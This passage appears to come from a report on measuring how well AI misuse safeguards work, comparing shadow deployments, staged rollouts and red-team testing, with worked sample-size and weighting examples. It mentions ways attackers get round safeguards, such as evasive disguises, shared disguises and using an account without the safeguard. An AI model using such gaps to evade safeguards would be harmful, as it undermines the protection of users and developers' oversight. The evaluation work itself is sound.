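The logs also come from past users. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They suggest sampling the most recent traffic. This reduces the error from ordinary changes in use, but not the error from users adapting to the safeguard.

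In a *shadow deployment*, the safeguard reads live conversations in their full context, so the developer doesn't need to reconstruct them. The replies that users receive show the outcome without the new safeguard. If the safeguard can only block, the outcome with it is either the same reply or no reply. If the safeguard is extra training to refuse, it changes the replies themselves, so the developer would have to generate a second reply in the background, which amounts to a replay on live traffic.

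Cunningham and colleagues' results show that live traffic is valuable even for measuring something as simple as the refusal rate. They set the thresholds of two classifier systems so that each refused 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. On production traffic, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The WildChat refusal rates were therefore too high for both systems, but by different factors, so no single correction would have fixed both.

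A shadow deployment cannot show what users would have done after a block, because the new safeguard never blocks anyone. It also lets through harmful replies that the new safeguard could have stopped. Letting them through is easier to justify when existing safeguards remain active and the shadow period is short.

In a staged rollout, the developer switches the safeguard on for a random share of users, say 10%, and compares harm per user between the users who have it and those who don't. Because users are assigned instead of requests, all of a user's retries and later turns count toward the same group. Dahabreh and colleagues mention a similar design in medicine, trials inside health-care systems that already keep records on every member. Another advantage of a rollout is that users don't have to volunteer. All five conditions hold for the period of the rollout if the users in it are a random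 sample of all users and one user's safeguard does not affect another user's results.

That proviso can fail if users share disguises across the two groups, or if an attacker with several accounts uses one without the safeguard. Attackers may also make some adaptations only once the safeguard covers everyone, because they then have a stronger reason to look for ways round it. Randomising whole organisations or countries would reduce contact between the groups, but would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

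Each user also shows only one potential outcome, so rollouts need large samples. If a harm occurs in one conversation per million and the safeguard halves that rate, the developer would need about 37 million conversations in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even if the conversations were independent. For the most serious harms, the primary objection is ethical, because a developer that believes a safeguard prevents help with weapons cannot reasonably withhold it from a control group to measure how much harm results.

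### What developer-written prompts add

Some harms are too rare for any of these designs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) estimates that its replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on red-teaming for rare but severe risks. Testers can also write requests that old logs don't contain, such as new kinds of attack or requests that use a tool the developer is about to launch.

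The red team's discoveries can also improve the sampling. Suppose the red team finds the evasive disguise, and the developer then finds that 50 of the 500 disguised requests on its list use it. The developer can replay all 50, with a weight of 1, and 150 of the other 450, with a weight of 3. If 30 of the 50 evasive requests and none of the others produce harm with the safeguard on, the estimated harm rate for disguised requests is 30/500 = 6%. The developer uses the red team's finding to choose which requests to sample more heavily, and still gets their frequency from the list. Because it replays all 50 evasive requests, the estimate doesn't depend on how many a random sample of 200 happens to include.

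A report on the safeguard should then give both kinds of evidence, each with its own population:

| | Sample of users' requests | Red-team test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 400 of 10,000 logged harmful requests | 1,000 prompts that testers wrote |
| Selection | Random, with known probabilities | Testers' judgment and earlier successes |
| Harm, safeguard off | 12.5% | 50% |
| Harm, safeguard on | 1.25%, possibly as high as 3.7% | 24.2% |
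| Use | Estimating harm among users in the logged period | Finding weaknesses to repair |
| Main gaps | Rare harms, unlogged traffic, adaptation | How often users send such prompts |

For the red-team test, the developer should also list the weaknesses found, the effort it took to find them and the number of attempts, since these are more informative about determined attackers than the average is. The developer should not merge the two sets of prompts, because counting all 1,400 equally would give a harm rate of 18% with the safeguard on, which is not the rate for either users or attackers.
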